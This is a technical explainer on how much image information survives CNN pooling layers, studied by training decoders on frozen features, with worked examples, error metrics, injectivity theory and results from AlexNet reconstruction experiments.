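# What pooling layers retain: reconstructing images from frozen features with a trained deconvolutional network

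## Background: pooling, frozen features and decoders

Reconstruction from frozen features is a way to find out how much of an image survives inside a neural network. A network trained to recognise objects turns a photograph into a succession of grids of numbers. At several points, a pooling layer shrinks those grids by replacing each small window of numbers with a single number, which loses some detail about where things were in the picture. To find out what remains, a researcher freezes the network so that it no longer changes, then trains a second network to reconstruct the photograph from the pooling layer's output. Whatever the second network gets right came either from that output or from what it learned about photographs in general during training, and the main difficulty in interpreting the result is telling the two apart.

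### What a convolutional network computes

A colour image enters a convolutional network as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. The first layer holds a set of filters (also "kernels"), which are small arrays of weights that training adjusts. Each filter slides across the image. At every position, the layer multiplies each weight by the number under it and adds up the products. The sum becomes one entry in a new grid, the filter's feature map. A filter spans all the channels, so a filter three pixels wide and three high has 27 weights on a colour image. A layer with 96 filters produces 96 feature maps, which are the channels of the next layer's input. Because the weights are the same at every position, a filter that responds to vertical edges responds to them anywhere in the image, and the position of a large value in the map corresponds to the position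 of the edge in the image.

After filtering, most networks apply rectification, or ReLU, which sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged (ReLU(x) = max(x, 0)). A filter need not stop at every position, and the distance between one stop and the next is called the stride. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, point out that a stride of two gives the same result as a stride of one followed by throwing away every second row and column. A convolution with a stride above one therefore downsamples and loses positions, as pooling does.

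Pooling also slides a window over a feature map, but it has no weights to learn. Max pooling keeps the largest number in the window and average pooling keeps the mean. If a window holds 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.0, max pooling gives 0.9 and average pooling gives 0.3. For a map i numbers wide, a window of width k and a stride s, the output is ⌊(i − k)/s⌋ + 1 numbers wide. The common choice of a 2 × 2 window with stride two therefore reduces a 32 × 32 map to 16 × 16. The layer pools each feature map separately, so the number of channels stays the same.

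A layer with pooling can output more numbers than it receives, even though each of its maps is smaller than the image. A realistic example is the first layer of the classifier that Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. The input is 224 × 224 pixels. The layer applies 96 filters of 7 × 7 with stride two, rectifies the result, takes the maximum over 3 × 3 windows with stride two, and evens out the contrast between maps. The output is 96 maps of 55 × 55. Each map has about a sixteenth as many positions as the image, but together they hold 290,400 numbers, compared with 150,528 in the image.

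Designers accept the loss of positions for three reasons. Smaller maps require less computation in every later layer, and pooling makes the output less sensitive to small shifts of the input. Pooling also widens the receptive field, the patch of the original image that can influence a given value in a feature map. Two 3 × 3 convolutions in a row have a receptive field of 5 × 5 pixels. Placing a 2 × 2 pooling layer of stride two between them increases it to 8 × 8, and the effect compounds as more pooling layers are added.

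### The method in four steps

1. Train a network on its own task, for instance sorting photographs into a thousand categories, with no regard to reconstruction.
2. Freeze it. None of its weights change after this point, and the numbers it computes for an image are its frozen features.
3. Pick a layer, such as the output of a pooling layer. Run many images through the frozen network and train a second network, the decoder, to predict each image's pixels from its features at that layer.
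4. Run new images through both networks and compare what comes out with the originals, by eye and with an error measure.

Freezing the encoder distinguishes this method from an ordinary autoencoder, in which the encoder and decoder train together. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) make this distinction in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, where they keep the encoder fixed and train only the decoder. If the encoder were also trained, its features would drift towards whatever makes reconstruction easy, and a good reconstruction would reveal little about the original classifier.

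### Three meanings of "deconvolutional network"

The usual name for the decoder is unfortunate, because the literature attaches it to at least three different things.

The oldest is a model of images in its own right. Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *Deconvolutional Networks*, wanted features that capture corners, junctions and parallel lines, and they complained that many existing detectors pool edge information and so destroy such cues. Their model writes each colour channel y_c of an image as a sum of feature maps z_k convolved with filters f_{k,c}. Many combinations of maps would do equally well, so a second term in the cost favours maps that are mostly zero:

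$$C = \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_c \Big\lVert \sum_k z_k * f_{k,c} - y_c \Big\rVert_2^2 + \sum_k |z_k|^p$$

Here λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity, and p is usually 1. Training uses no labels and alternates between finding the best maps for the current filters and improving the filters for the current maps. The word "deconvolution" is fair, since finding the maps means undoing a convolution. But Zeiler and colleagues have no encoder, so every new image requires a fresh optimisation. They also put no pooling between the layers and use no second, already trained network.

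The next meaning is the "deconvnet" of Zeiler and Fergus (2013). They took the name from *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning* (Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus, 2011), a follow-up to the 2010 model, but dropped the learning, so no part of the deconvnet is trained on reconstruction. It attaches to a trained classifier. They keep one activation, set all the others in its layer to zero, and run the classifier's own filters backwards, each flipped vertically and horizontally, until they reach the pixels. At each pooling layer, the recorded positions of the maxima, called "switches", determine where the values go. The resulting picture shows which structure in that particular image excited the activation, but it is not an estimate of the whole image.

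The trained decoder in the four steps above is different from the deconvnet, and Dosovitskiy and Brox warn against confusing the two. They build the decoder from layers they prefer to call "up-convolutional", though they note that others often say "deconvolutional". Such a layer first enlarges a feature map by replacing each number with a 2 × 2 block that has the number in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. It then applies an ordinary convolution with newly learned filters. A related operation, the transposed convolution, does the enlarging and filtering in one step. Dumoulin and Visin argue against calling it a deconvolution, because in mathematics a deconvolution is the inverse of a convolution and a transposed convolution is not. For example, a 3 × 3 filter reduces a 4 × 4 map to 2 × 2, and the transposed convolution restores the 4 × 4 shape but not the original sixteen numbers.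 The survey *Recent Advances in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) still uses "deconvolution", for consistency with most of the literature.

The confusion also affects one of the main experiments on pooling. In *S3Pool*, a paper about a pooling layer that keeps rows and columns at random, Zhai, Wu and colleagues (2016) stack a "deconvolutional network" on frozen layers and train its output to reproduce the input images. They cite the 2010 paper for the term, but the network they describe is a trained decoder. The 2010 model takes no features from another network and finds its own maps by optimisation.

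### Measuring the error

The plainest measure of a reconstruction is the mean squared error (MSE): subtract each pixel value of the reconstruction from the original's, square the difference, and average over all pixels and colour channels. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1 it is

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

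The 1 in the numerator is the square of the largest possible pixel value (*Multi-exposure HDR Imaging*, 2026). *FDIR* (2026) uses 8-bit images, so its numerator is 255², but the score is the same because the squared error grows by the same factor. If every pixel is off by 0.1, the MSE is 0.01 and the PSNR is 20 dB. Halving the squared error adds about 3 dB. Dosovitskiy and Brox instead report the Euclidean distance between the reconstruction and the original, divided by the average distance between two images in the test set. On that scale, 0 is perfect and a score near 1 is no better than returning an unrelated photograph.

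All of these favour cautious reconstructions. Suppose the features reveal that a patch contains fine black and white stripes but not which stripes are black. A decoder that outputs uniform grey is off by 0.5 at every pixel, for a squared error of 0.25. A decoder that outputs crisp stripes has an error of 0 if it guesses the arrangement correctly and 1 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.5. The grey patch has the lower average error, although it looks much less like the original. Squared error also counts every pixel equally, and *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) warns that a reconstruction can score well while losing detail that some task depends on. For example, if an object of 8 × 8 pixels in a 256 × 256 image were wrong by 0.5 at every pixel and everything else were exact, the PSNR would still be about 36 dB.

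LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, is an attempt to get closer to human judgement. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, run both images through a trained network and compare the features instead of the pixels:

$$d(x,\hat{x}) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w} \big\lVert w_l \odot (y^l_{hw} - \hat{y}^l_{hw}) \big\rVert_2^2$$

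At each layer l, with maps of height H_l and width W_l, y and ŷ are the two images' features at position (h, w), scaled to unit length across the channels. The weights w_l set how much each channel counts, and the researchers fitted them to people's answers about which of two distorted patches was closer to an original. A lower LPIPS score means a closer match. In their tests, plain squared distance agreed with people's choices 63.2% of the time, and the unweighted features of three standard classifiers agreed between 67.0% and 68.9% of the time. People agreed with one another only 73.9% of the time, so the gain is larger than it looks. LPIPS penalizes blur more than squared error does. However, a difference that leaves the comparison network's features unchanged does not affect the score, which is a problem when the network under study resembles the comparison network.

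The last measure, rFID, does not compare images in pairs at all. It rests on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, devised for judging image generators. They pass a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception-v3, an image classifier, and take the features from its last pooling layer. For each set they compute the mean m and the covariance matrix C of those features, and then the distance

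$$d^2 = \lVert m - m_w\rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C + C_w - 2(C C_w)^{1/2}\big)$$

where the subscript w marks the real images and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score rose steadily as they added blur or noise. For rFID the second set consists of reconstructions. In *LoopVAE* (2026), for example, the same 50,000 ImageNet validation images supply both the real set and the inputs to the decoder.

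A low rFID means that the reconstructions, taken together, have the statistics of real photographs. The formula doesn't compare each reconstruction with its original. A decoder that returned a different photograph from the same set for each input, using every photograph once, would score zero, the best possible score. rFID alone is therefore weak evidence of what a pooling layer retains.

In practice, one measure can improve while another worsens. *FeaTok* (2026) reports on encoder-decoder pairs built for image generation and trained to match either pixels or features. For DINOv3, a vision encoder trained without labels, switching from pixels to features lowered PSNR from 20.61 to 17.45, roughly doubling the squared error, but improved the measures that compare whole sets of images.

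### How the method arose

Dosovitskiy and Brox trace attempts to run neural networks backwards to a 1986 paper by Williams and a 1989 paper by Linden and Kindermann. They name Bishop's 1995 textbook as the closest precedent for using a second network to invert the first. Later work inverted hand-designed image descriptors. Vondrick and colleagues inverted a histogram of edge directions in 2013, and Kato and Harada inverted another descriptor in 2014. In 2015 Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted deep networks by adjusting an image step by step until its features matched a given feature vector. Later that year Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced this search, which had to start afresh for every image, with a decoder trained once per layer. In 2016 Zhai and colleagues applied this kind of decoder to pooling layers that sample at random.

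More recently, the same construction, a frozen vision encoder with a decoder trained on its features, has been called a representation autoencoder and used mainly for image generation. A further model learns to produce new features, and the decoder turns them into pictures. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still introduces representation autoencoders with the older question of whether features learned without any reconstruction target can be decoded at all. In October 2026, Calvo-González, Saied and Fleuret reintroduced pooling in *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion*, placing a pooling step between the frozen encoder and the decoder and training it together with the decoder.

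## What a pooling layer discards, and when the loss can be undone

Max pooling with 2 × 2 windows and stride two keeps one number in four. The other three may be recoverable from the rest of the layer's output, because many filters respond to the same patch of the image.

### The two steps of max pooling

Write x_{n,i,j} for the number in row i and column j of feature map n. With windows of k × k and a stride of s, the pooled output is

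$$z_{n,i,j} = \max_{0 \le a,b < k} x_{n,\,(i-1)s+1+a,\,(j-1)s+1+b}$$

where windows stop at the edge of the map. Zhai and colleagues split the operation into two steps. The first takes the maximum at every position, which is max pooling with stride one. The second keeps the top left entry of each s × s block and drops the others:

$$o = \mathcal{P}_k^1(x), \qquad z_{n,i,j} = o_{n,\,(i-1)s+1,\,(j-1)s+1}$$

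The split allowed them to leave the maximum alone and make only the second step random. For k = s = 2, the two steps turn a 4 × 4 map x into o and then z:

$$x=\begin{pmatrix}1&3&0&2\\4&2&1&0\\0&1&5&2\\2&0&3&1\end{pmatrix}\;\to\; o=\begin{pmatrix}4&3&2&2\\4&5&5&2\\2&5&5&2\\2&3&3&1\end{pmatrix}\;\to\; z=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&5\end{pmatrix}$$

The first step already loses something. The 1 in the top left corner of x lies in only one window, which also contains a 4, so changing it to 0 would leave o exactly as it is. The second step loses more, as a different map x′ shows:

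$$x'=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&2&0\\0&4&0&0\\2&0&0&0\\0&0&0&5\end{pmatrix}\;\to\; o'=\begin{pmatrix}4&4&2&0\\4&4&0&0\\2&0&5&5\\0&0&5&5\end{pmatrix}\;\to\; z'=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&5\end{pmatrix}$$

The pooled outputs are identical, although o and o′ differ at eleven of their sixteen positions. A pooled value of 4 means only that the largest entry in the window is 4. If the entries are non-negative whole numbers, just over a billion maps pool to this z.

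Now suppose that x and x′ are two tiny grey images and that the filter so far has simply copied the image. Add a second filter that subtracts from each pixel its right-hand neighbour, counting anything beyond the edge as 0. Max pooling the second filter's map gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&2\\2&3\end{pmatrix}\ \text{for } x \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&5\end{pmatrix}\ \text{for } x'$$

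so the pooled output as a whole does distinguish the two images. Eight numbers cannot determine sixteen, and many other pairs of images still coincide, but further filters can separate those too.

### Counting values before and after pooling

Networks usually add filters as their maps shrink. The table shows how the number of values changes through two networks. The first is the classifier that Zhai and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. The second is AlexNet, the ImageNet classifier that Dosovitskiy and Brox inverted.

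| Point in the network | Shape | Values | Relative to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network: image | 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 | 1 |
| first pooling output | 16 × 16 × 96 | 24,576 | 8 |
| second pooling output | 8 × 8 × 192 | 12,288 | 4 |
| AlexNet: image | 227 × 227 × 3 | 154,587 | 1 |
| first pooling output | 27 × 27 × 96 | 69,984 | 0.45 |
| second pooling output | 13 × 13 × 256 | 43,264 | 0.28 |
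| last pooling output | 6 × 6 × 256 | 9,216 | 0.06 |

AlexNet's first pooling layer has a ratio below 1, so it must give some different inputs the same output. No continuous function can turn N numbers into fewer than N and still give every possible input its own output. But the possible inputs include random static, so the inputs that share an output need not be photographs.

When Dosovitskiy and Brox trained AlexNet's weights together with the decoder's, they could reconstruct the image almost perfectly from the 9,216 values of the last pooling output. With AlexNet's weights frozen, the reconstructions were clearly worse. Most of the loss at that depth therefore comes from training AlexNet only to classify, rather than from the number of values. Near the input, the architecture matters more. AlexNet's first layer has a stride of four, followed by pooling, and even the jointly trained networks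 had a fairly high error there. The error fell a great deal when Dosovitskiy and Brox removed that stride.

A ratio above 1 does not guarantee that the loss can be undone, since 12,288 copies of one number carry no more information than the number itself. Recovery also depends on whether the filters differ enough from one another.

### Pooling as a norm

Bruna, Szlam and LeCun (2013), in *Signal recovery from Pooling Representations*, worked out conditions under which pooling loses nothing. Their layer takes an input x of N numbers and computes its responses ⟨x, f_j⟩ to M filters, which they divide into K separate pools of L filters each. The output for pool k is the ℓ_p norm of its responses:

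$$P_p(x)_k = \Big(\sum_{j \in I_k} |\langle x, f_j\rangle|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

where I_k lists the filters in the pool. For p = 1 this is the sum of the absolute responses, which is average pooling up to a constant factor if the responses are non-negative. As p goes to infinity it becomes the largest absolute response, which is max pooling. Ordinary spatial pooling is the special case in which a pool contains one filter placed at several neighbouring positions.

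The L responses in a pool form a vector with a length and a direction. Bruna and colleagues interpret the length as "what", or how strongly some template is present, and the direction as "where", or the template's position or pose. Pooling keeps the length and discards the direction. Recovering x is then a version of phase retrieval, the problem of reconstructing a signal from the sizes of its measurements without their signs or phases, which also arises in X-ray imaging. They argue that enough overlapping measurements of "what" can determine "where", because only one arrangement fits them all.

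Since the formula uses absolute values, x and −x always give the same output. The best one can hope for is recovery up to sign, so the natural distance between two inputs is d(x, x′) = min(‖x − x′‖, ‖x + x′‖). It is not enough that different inputs have different outputs (injectivity), because the outputs could differ by so little that rounding or noise would hide the difference. Bruna and colleagues therefore look for constants A and B with

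$$A\,d(x,x') \le \lVert P_p(x) - P_p(x')\rVert \le B\,d(x,x')$$

for all pairs of inputs. The lower Lipschitz constant A measures how stable the inversion is. If A is 0.01, an error of 0.1 in the features could correspond to an error as large as 10 in the image. The upper constant is the easy one: a lemma in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) shows that the max-pooling step never increases the distance between two inputs if its windows don't overlap. But nothing similar holds from below, as x and x′ in the example above demonstrate.

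Bruna and colleagues state that, with random Gaussian filters, the layer is injective up to sign with probability 1 if K ≥ 4N for max pooling and for p = 1, and if K ≥ 2N − 1 for p = 2. The pool size affects A but not injectivity.

Counting equations shows why a condition of this kind should suffice. Suppose two inputs x and x′ have the same max-pooled output. Then in each pool, the winning filter's response to x equals plus or minus the winning filter's response to x′, which gives one linear equation per pool. The pair (x, x′) has 2N unknown coordinates, so 2N random equations normally leave only the solution where both inputs are zero. The exceptions are pools where the same filter wins for both inputs. Their equations involve only x − x′ or only x + x′, and N equations of either kind force that difference or sum to be zero, so x′ is x or −x. There are finitely many combinations of winners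 and signs, so with probability 1 the argument holds for all of them.

This argument needs only 2N pools. The published proof treats the pools with different winners separately and relies on having N + 1 of them, which is too few (two random planes in three-dimensional space meet in a line, not just at the origin). Counting all the equations together repairs the proof and halves the number of pools required. Bruna and colleagues suspected that their condition was not tight.

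### Inverting pooled digits and image patches

Bruna and colleagues also tried to recover inputs from their pooled outputs. Their algorithm starts from a guess, computes its filter responses, rescales each pool so that its norm matches the recorded value, finds the input that best fits the rescaled responses, and repeats. It can get stuck if the starting guess is bad, so they started from the first principal component (the main common direction) of the ten training examples with the most similar pooled outputs. They used pools of two filters and scored each result by the squared cosine of the angle between the recovered and true signals, where 1 is perfect up to sign and scale.

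On MNIST handwritten digits, compressed to 100 numbers per image, reconstruction was exact by 130 pools. PhaseLift, a general phase-retrieval method that uses no training examples, scored 0.48 with the same number of pools. Another test used 16 × 16 grey patches from photographs (256 numbers each), with 900,000 patches for training and 100,000 for testing. With 330 pools, the trained method scored 0.97 and PhaseLift scored 0.39.

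Both successes needed only about 1.3 pools per input value, far below the theorem's 4, because digits and photographs fill only a small part of the space of all inputs and the starting guess exploits this. The recovered detail therefore came partly from the training set, a problem that trained decoders share. Max, sum and ℓ_2 pooling were about equally hard to invert. Rectifying the responses before pooling made recovery easier from a random start, but not always from a learned one. Bruna and colleagues caution that a different algorithm might change these comparisons.

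### From random filters to trained networks

The theorem does not apply to the second pooling output of the CIFAR-10 network, even though the output's size, 12,288, is exactly 4 × 3,072 and so just meets the required count. A convolutional network pools shifted copies of the same filter, not independent filters, and training makes the filters more dependent still. The network also rectifies its responses, and Bruna and colleagues left out random rectified pooling because fewer than N filters might stay active for some inputs. Finally, even if each of the several layers before that output were stable, their lower constants would multiply, so three layers with A = 0.1 would guarantee only 0.001. Later work has dealt with several of these obstacles, mostly one at a time.

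Max filtering is the closest match to max pooling in a convolutional network. It takes the largest response of a template over a whole group of transformations of the image. If the group consists of all shifts that wrap around the edges, this is convolution with one filter followed by a maximum over the entire map. According to *Injectivity, stability, and positive definiteness of max filtering* (2022), 2*d* generic templates are enough to determine an input of *d* numbers up to a transformation in the group. For a 32 × 32 grey image, 2,048 templates would be enough, but the size of the shift could not be recovered.

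*Group-invariant max filtering* (2022) left open whether injectivity always implies stability. *Estimating the Euclidean distortion of an orbit space* (2025) reports that it does for finite groups. But the guarantee is weak. For random templates, the bound on the ratio B/A grows at least as fast as the group's size to the power 5/2, a factor of about 34 million for the 1,024 shifts of a 32 × 32 image. Real networks also differ from this setting in using small filters and small windows. Small windows help because each window's position narrows down where the maximum was.

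*Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2020) gives the exact condition for a ReLU layer without pooling to be injective, meaning that its output determines its input: for every input x, the filters whose response to x is not negative must span the whole input space. The paper also shows that Bruna and colleagues' earlier criterion for rectified layers is not equivalent to injectivity. A layer needs at least two outputs per input number, and two can be enough. For example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) together determine a number x, but ReLU(x) alone does not.

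Random filters need many more outputs. Any given input activates about half of the filters, so slightly more than two outputs per input number are enough for a typical input, but injectivity depends on the worst input. With 2.1 outputs per input number, Puthawala and colleagues constructed an input that activates too few filters by scaling the filters to equal length, averaging them and reversing the sign. Some blends of that input with MNIST digits were also unrecoverable. Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues (2023), in *Injectivity of ReLU networks*, used methods from statistical physics to predict a sharp threshold near 6.7. Xie (2026), in *The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer*, proved that the threshold exists and lies between 4 and 7, with numerical estimates near 6.698. As the layer grows, the probability that it is injective tends to 0 below the threshold and to 1 above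 it.

Stability guarantees have also improved. Puthawala and colleagues bounded the lower Lipschitz constant from below by the smallest singular value of any set of active filters, divided by √(2m) for a layer with m outputs. In *Optimal lower Lipschitz bounds for ReLU layers, saturation, and phase retrieval*, Freeman and Haider (2025) replaced √(2m) with 2 for layers of any size. For a layer with 12,288 outputs, this makes the guaranteed bound about 78 times larger. The new bound is also nearly the best possible, because the true constant can never exceed the singular value itself.

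Stojnic (2024), in *Deep ReLU networks*, calculated upper bounds on the total expansion that random rectified layers without pooling need to be injective: 6.70 for one layer, 8.27 for two, 9.49 for three and 10.12 for four. By comparison, expanding the input 6.7 times at every layer would give a total of about 2,000 after four layers. Puthawala and colleagues proved that a network can be injective even if some of its layers are not injective on their own domains. It can alternately expand and shrink its representation, provided that the shrinking steps are random linear maps and keep at least 2n + 1 numbers for an n-dimensional input. Their result does not extend to max pooling, which is not linear.

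For trained weights, the evidence is experimental. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how much of a convolutional layer's input can be recovered from its output in nine classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each layer, they fitted a linear decoder that takes the layer's output at one position and predicts the small input patch the filters read there. Their score is the share of the patches' variance that the decoder recovers on new images. In seven of the nine networks, the score fell from about 1.0 at the first layer with filters larger than 1 × 1 to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last such layer.

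The ratio of inputs to outputs predicted these scores less well than a ratio adjusted for the data, which is the number of principal components that hold 98% of the patches' variance divided by the number of filters. Four layers of ResNet50, a common image classifier, all compress 1,152 numbers to 128, a factor of 9, but their scores were 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. Their adjusted ratios, in the same order, were 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6.

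Spiridonov and colleagues also compared trained weights with random ones, which tests whether theorems about random filters are a fair guide to trained layers. They added four CIFAR-trained networks to the nine, and trained weights preserved less on average in 10 of the 13. The gap was mostly small, but it reached 0.10 in AlexNet. Training may cause part of the gap by changing how often filters are active. When Spiridonov and colleagues gave random filters the same activity rates as the trained ones, the scores fell in all 13 networks. Theorems about random filters therefore seem to somewhat overestimate how much trained layers preserve.

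These scores understate what a whole layer retains. Neighbouring patches overlap, so information missing from the output at one position may be present at the next, and a stronger decoder recovers more than a linear one. The experiment also omits pooling. No existing theorem covers a trained network with shared filters, rectification and several pooling layers, so researchers have to measure the loss in such a network with a decoder that uses all the positions and channels at once.

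## Training a decoder on frozen features

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained their decoders on every channel and position of a layer's output, minimising only the squared error between the reconstruction and the original image. Each reconstruction therefore approximates the average of the natural images that could have produced those features, and it is blurry where those images differ.

### The expected pre-image

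A pre-image of a feature vector is any image that produces it. Let x be a random photograph and φ its features. The decoder f should minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - f(\varphi)\rVert^2$$

Consider only the photographs that share one feature vector φ₀, and let m be their average, weighted by how probable each one is. If the decoder outputs some image y for φ₀, its expected error splits into two parts:

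$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x-y\rVert^2 \mid \varphi_0\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x-m\rVert^2 \mid \varphi_0\big] + \lVert m-y\rVert^2$$

The cross term, 2(m − y) · E[x − m | φ₀], vanishes because deviations from an average themselves average to zero. The first part is the variance of the photographs around m, summed over pixels, and doesn't depend on the decoder. The second part is zero only when y = m. An ideal decoder therefore outputs m, which Dosovitskiy and Brox call the expected pre-image, and its remaining error is the variance that the features leave unresolved.

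The smallest case has two pixels and one max-pooling window. One pixel is bright (1) and the other dark (0), with both arrangements equally likely. The pooled value is 1 either way. The expected pre-image is (½, ½), which always has a squared error of ½. A decoder that always guessed (1, 0) would have a squared error of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 1.

Blur of this kind marks detail that the features do not determine, but its strength also depends on the photographs. If the left pixel is the bright one nine times in ten, the best output is (0.9, 0.1) and the expected error falls to 0.18. The reconstruction looks much sharper, although pooling has still discarded the position. In the same way, a decoder can colour grass green from features of a grey image. Sharpness is therefore weaker evidence about the features than blur is, and even blur can come from a decoder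 that is too small or undertrained.

If the features carry no information, the expected pre-image is the average of the whole dataset, a greyish image without structure. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) applied the 2015 method to DETR, an object detector that passes the output of a convolutional network through transformer layers. Reconstructions from its late stages had a similar grey tone, which they attribute to the decoder filling gaps with dataset averages.

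The expected pre-image need not be a pre-image itself. For example, max pooling maps both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1, but maps their average, (½, ½), to ½. Average pooling is linear, so it gives ½ for all three. The effect is large in AlexNet. In *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) fed the reconstructions of a squared-error decoder back into the network. At FC6, the first fully connected layer, the resulting features differed from the originals by 79% of the average distance between two images' features.

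### The decoder for AlexNet's last pooling layer

AlexNet has five convolutional layers, CONV1 to CONV5, and three fully connected ones, FC6 to FC8, in which every output depends on every input. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate decoder for each. The one for CONV5 starts from the output of the last pooling layer, which is 6 × 6 × 256:

| Step | Filter size | Enlargement | Output | Weights |
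|---|---|---|---|---|
| convolution 1 | 3 × 3 | none | 6 × 6 × 256 | 589,824 |
| convolution 2 | 3 × 3 | none | 6 × 6 × 256 | 589,824 |
| convolution 3 | 3 × 3 | none | 6 × 6 × 256 | 589,824 |
| up-convolution 1 | 5 × 5 | 2× | 12 × 12 × 256 | 1,638,400 |
| up-convolution 2 | 5 × 5 | 2× | 24 × 24 × 128 | 819,200 |
| up-convolution 3 | 5 × 5 | 2× | 48 × 48 × 64 | 204,800 |
| up-convolution 4 | 5 × 5 | 2× | 96 × 96 × 32 | 51,200 |
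| up-convolution 5 | 5 × 5 | 2× | 192 × 192 × 3 | 2,400 |

The decoder has about 4.5 million weights, excluding biases. Its three plain convolutions combine information from neighbouring positions before upsampling begins. Each up-convolution then inserts zeros between the values, so a 5 × 5 window covers nine, six or four real values, depending on its position, and the filter learns to fill the gaps from these. The decoder isn't given the positions of the maxima, so it has to infer where each one was in its pooling window.

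After each layer, the decoder applies a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.2 instead of setting them to zero. Training used the ImageNet training set in batches of 64 images and the Adam optimiser (β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999), a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. For most decoders, the learning rate started at 0.001 and fell towards the end of training. Decoders for shallow layers took 15 passes through the data, and those for deep layers took up to 60. A trained decoder reconstructs an image in about 5 milliseconds.

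AlexNet's input is 227 × 227 but the reconstructions are 192 × 192, so Dosovitskiy and Brox enlarged them by interpolation before measuring the error. The smaller output cannot hold the finest detail of the original, even if the features retain it.

### Errors from layer to layer

Reconstructions from the convolutional layers closely resembled the input and lost fine detail with depth. From FC6 onwards they were plainly blurred, though colours and the rough positions of large objects survived even from FC8, the 1,000 class scores. In 2016 Dosovitskiy and Brox listed the errors for the four deepest layers, as a percentage of the average distance between two test images:

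| Features | Pixel error of the decoder | Pixel variance left over (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| CONV5, after pooling | 35% | 25% |
| FC6 | 51% | 52% |
| FC7 | 56% | 63% |
| FC8 | 58% | 67% |

The last column converts the errors into shares of pixel variance, which are easier to interpret. The squared distance between two unrelated images is on average twice the squared distance from an image to the dataset mean, so a decoder that always returned the mean image would score about 1/√2, or 71%, not 100%. Doubling the square of the error therefore gives the share of the pixel variance that the decoder fails to explain. This is approximate because the published figures average distances, not their squares. By this estimate, the decoder recovered about three quarters of the variance from the last pooling output and a third from the class scores.

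The 2015 paper reports roughly twice as much error from FC6 as from CONV5. In the later figures the ratio is about 1.5, or 2.1 for squared errors. Either way, this is the largest jump among the deep layers, and pooling does not cause it, because there is no pooling between CONV5 and FC6. The fully connected layer reduces 9,216 values to 4,096 and no longer keeps them on a grid. The decoder for fully connected layers also has a different design, which ends at 128 × 128 pixels, so lost resolution in the decoder may explain a little of the gap.

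In a small experiment, Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered an image's colour from AlexNet's class scores, where one would expect the least information to survive. They changed the hue of a red apple to green and then to blue. AlexNet's top answer changed from pomegranate to Granny Smith to croquet ball, and the decoder recovered the colour each time. It relied mainly on the many small scores, and removing the five largest did little harm to the reconstruction.

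These results come from a 2012 classifier and small decoders from 2015. The percentages are of historical interest, and a stronger decoder lowers them. When Dosovitskiy and Brox added more convolutional layers to the decoder and trained it on pixel error alone, the error from FC6 fell from 51% to 46% without any change to AlexNet.

### Training the encoder as well

Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained AlexNet together with the decoder to make autoencoders, which indicate how much image information the architecture can preserve. They use the difference between an autoencoder's reconstruction error and the frozen network's to estimate how much image information is lost by training AlexNet for classification.

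At the fully connected layers, even the autoencoders' images blurred, but far less than with frozen weights. This gap probably overestimates how much information the frozen network loses. Joint training arranges the features to suit this particular decoder, whereas a frozen network may hold information in a form that a decoder with 4.5 million weights cannot recover, and the gap counts that information as lost.

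Surprisingly, the autoencoders' error was lowest from CONV4, not CONV1. Dosovitskiy and Brox attribute the high error at CONV1 to the first layer's stride and pooling. They suggest that error then falls with depth because deeper decoders can learn more about what photographs look like. Beyond CONV4, the effect of compression outweighs this gain.

Depth cannot restore information, however. AlexNet computes CONV4's output from CONV1's alone, so a decoder for CONV1 could begin by applying the layers up to CONV4 and would then do at least as well. That it did worse means the CONV1 decoder was too weak to reach the expected pre-image, and some of the error blamed on stride and pooling belongs to the decoder. (Not all of it, given how much removing the stride helped.)

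In newer networks too, a measured error is only an upper limit on what the features leave undetermined, and the limit can be loose. Rathjens and colleagues inverted a frozen Swin Transformer, an image classifier that shrinks its grid of features in stages. A small decoder reached a PSNR of 38.3 dB from the patch embedding at the network's entrance. A larger decoder reached 44.3 dB, about a quarter of the squared error, from the end of the first stage. Swin computes the first stage from the patch embedding, so the embedding must contain information about the image that the small decoder failed to recover.

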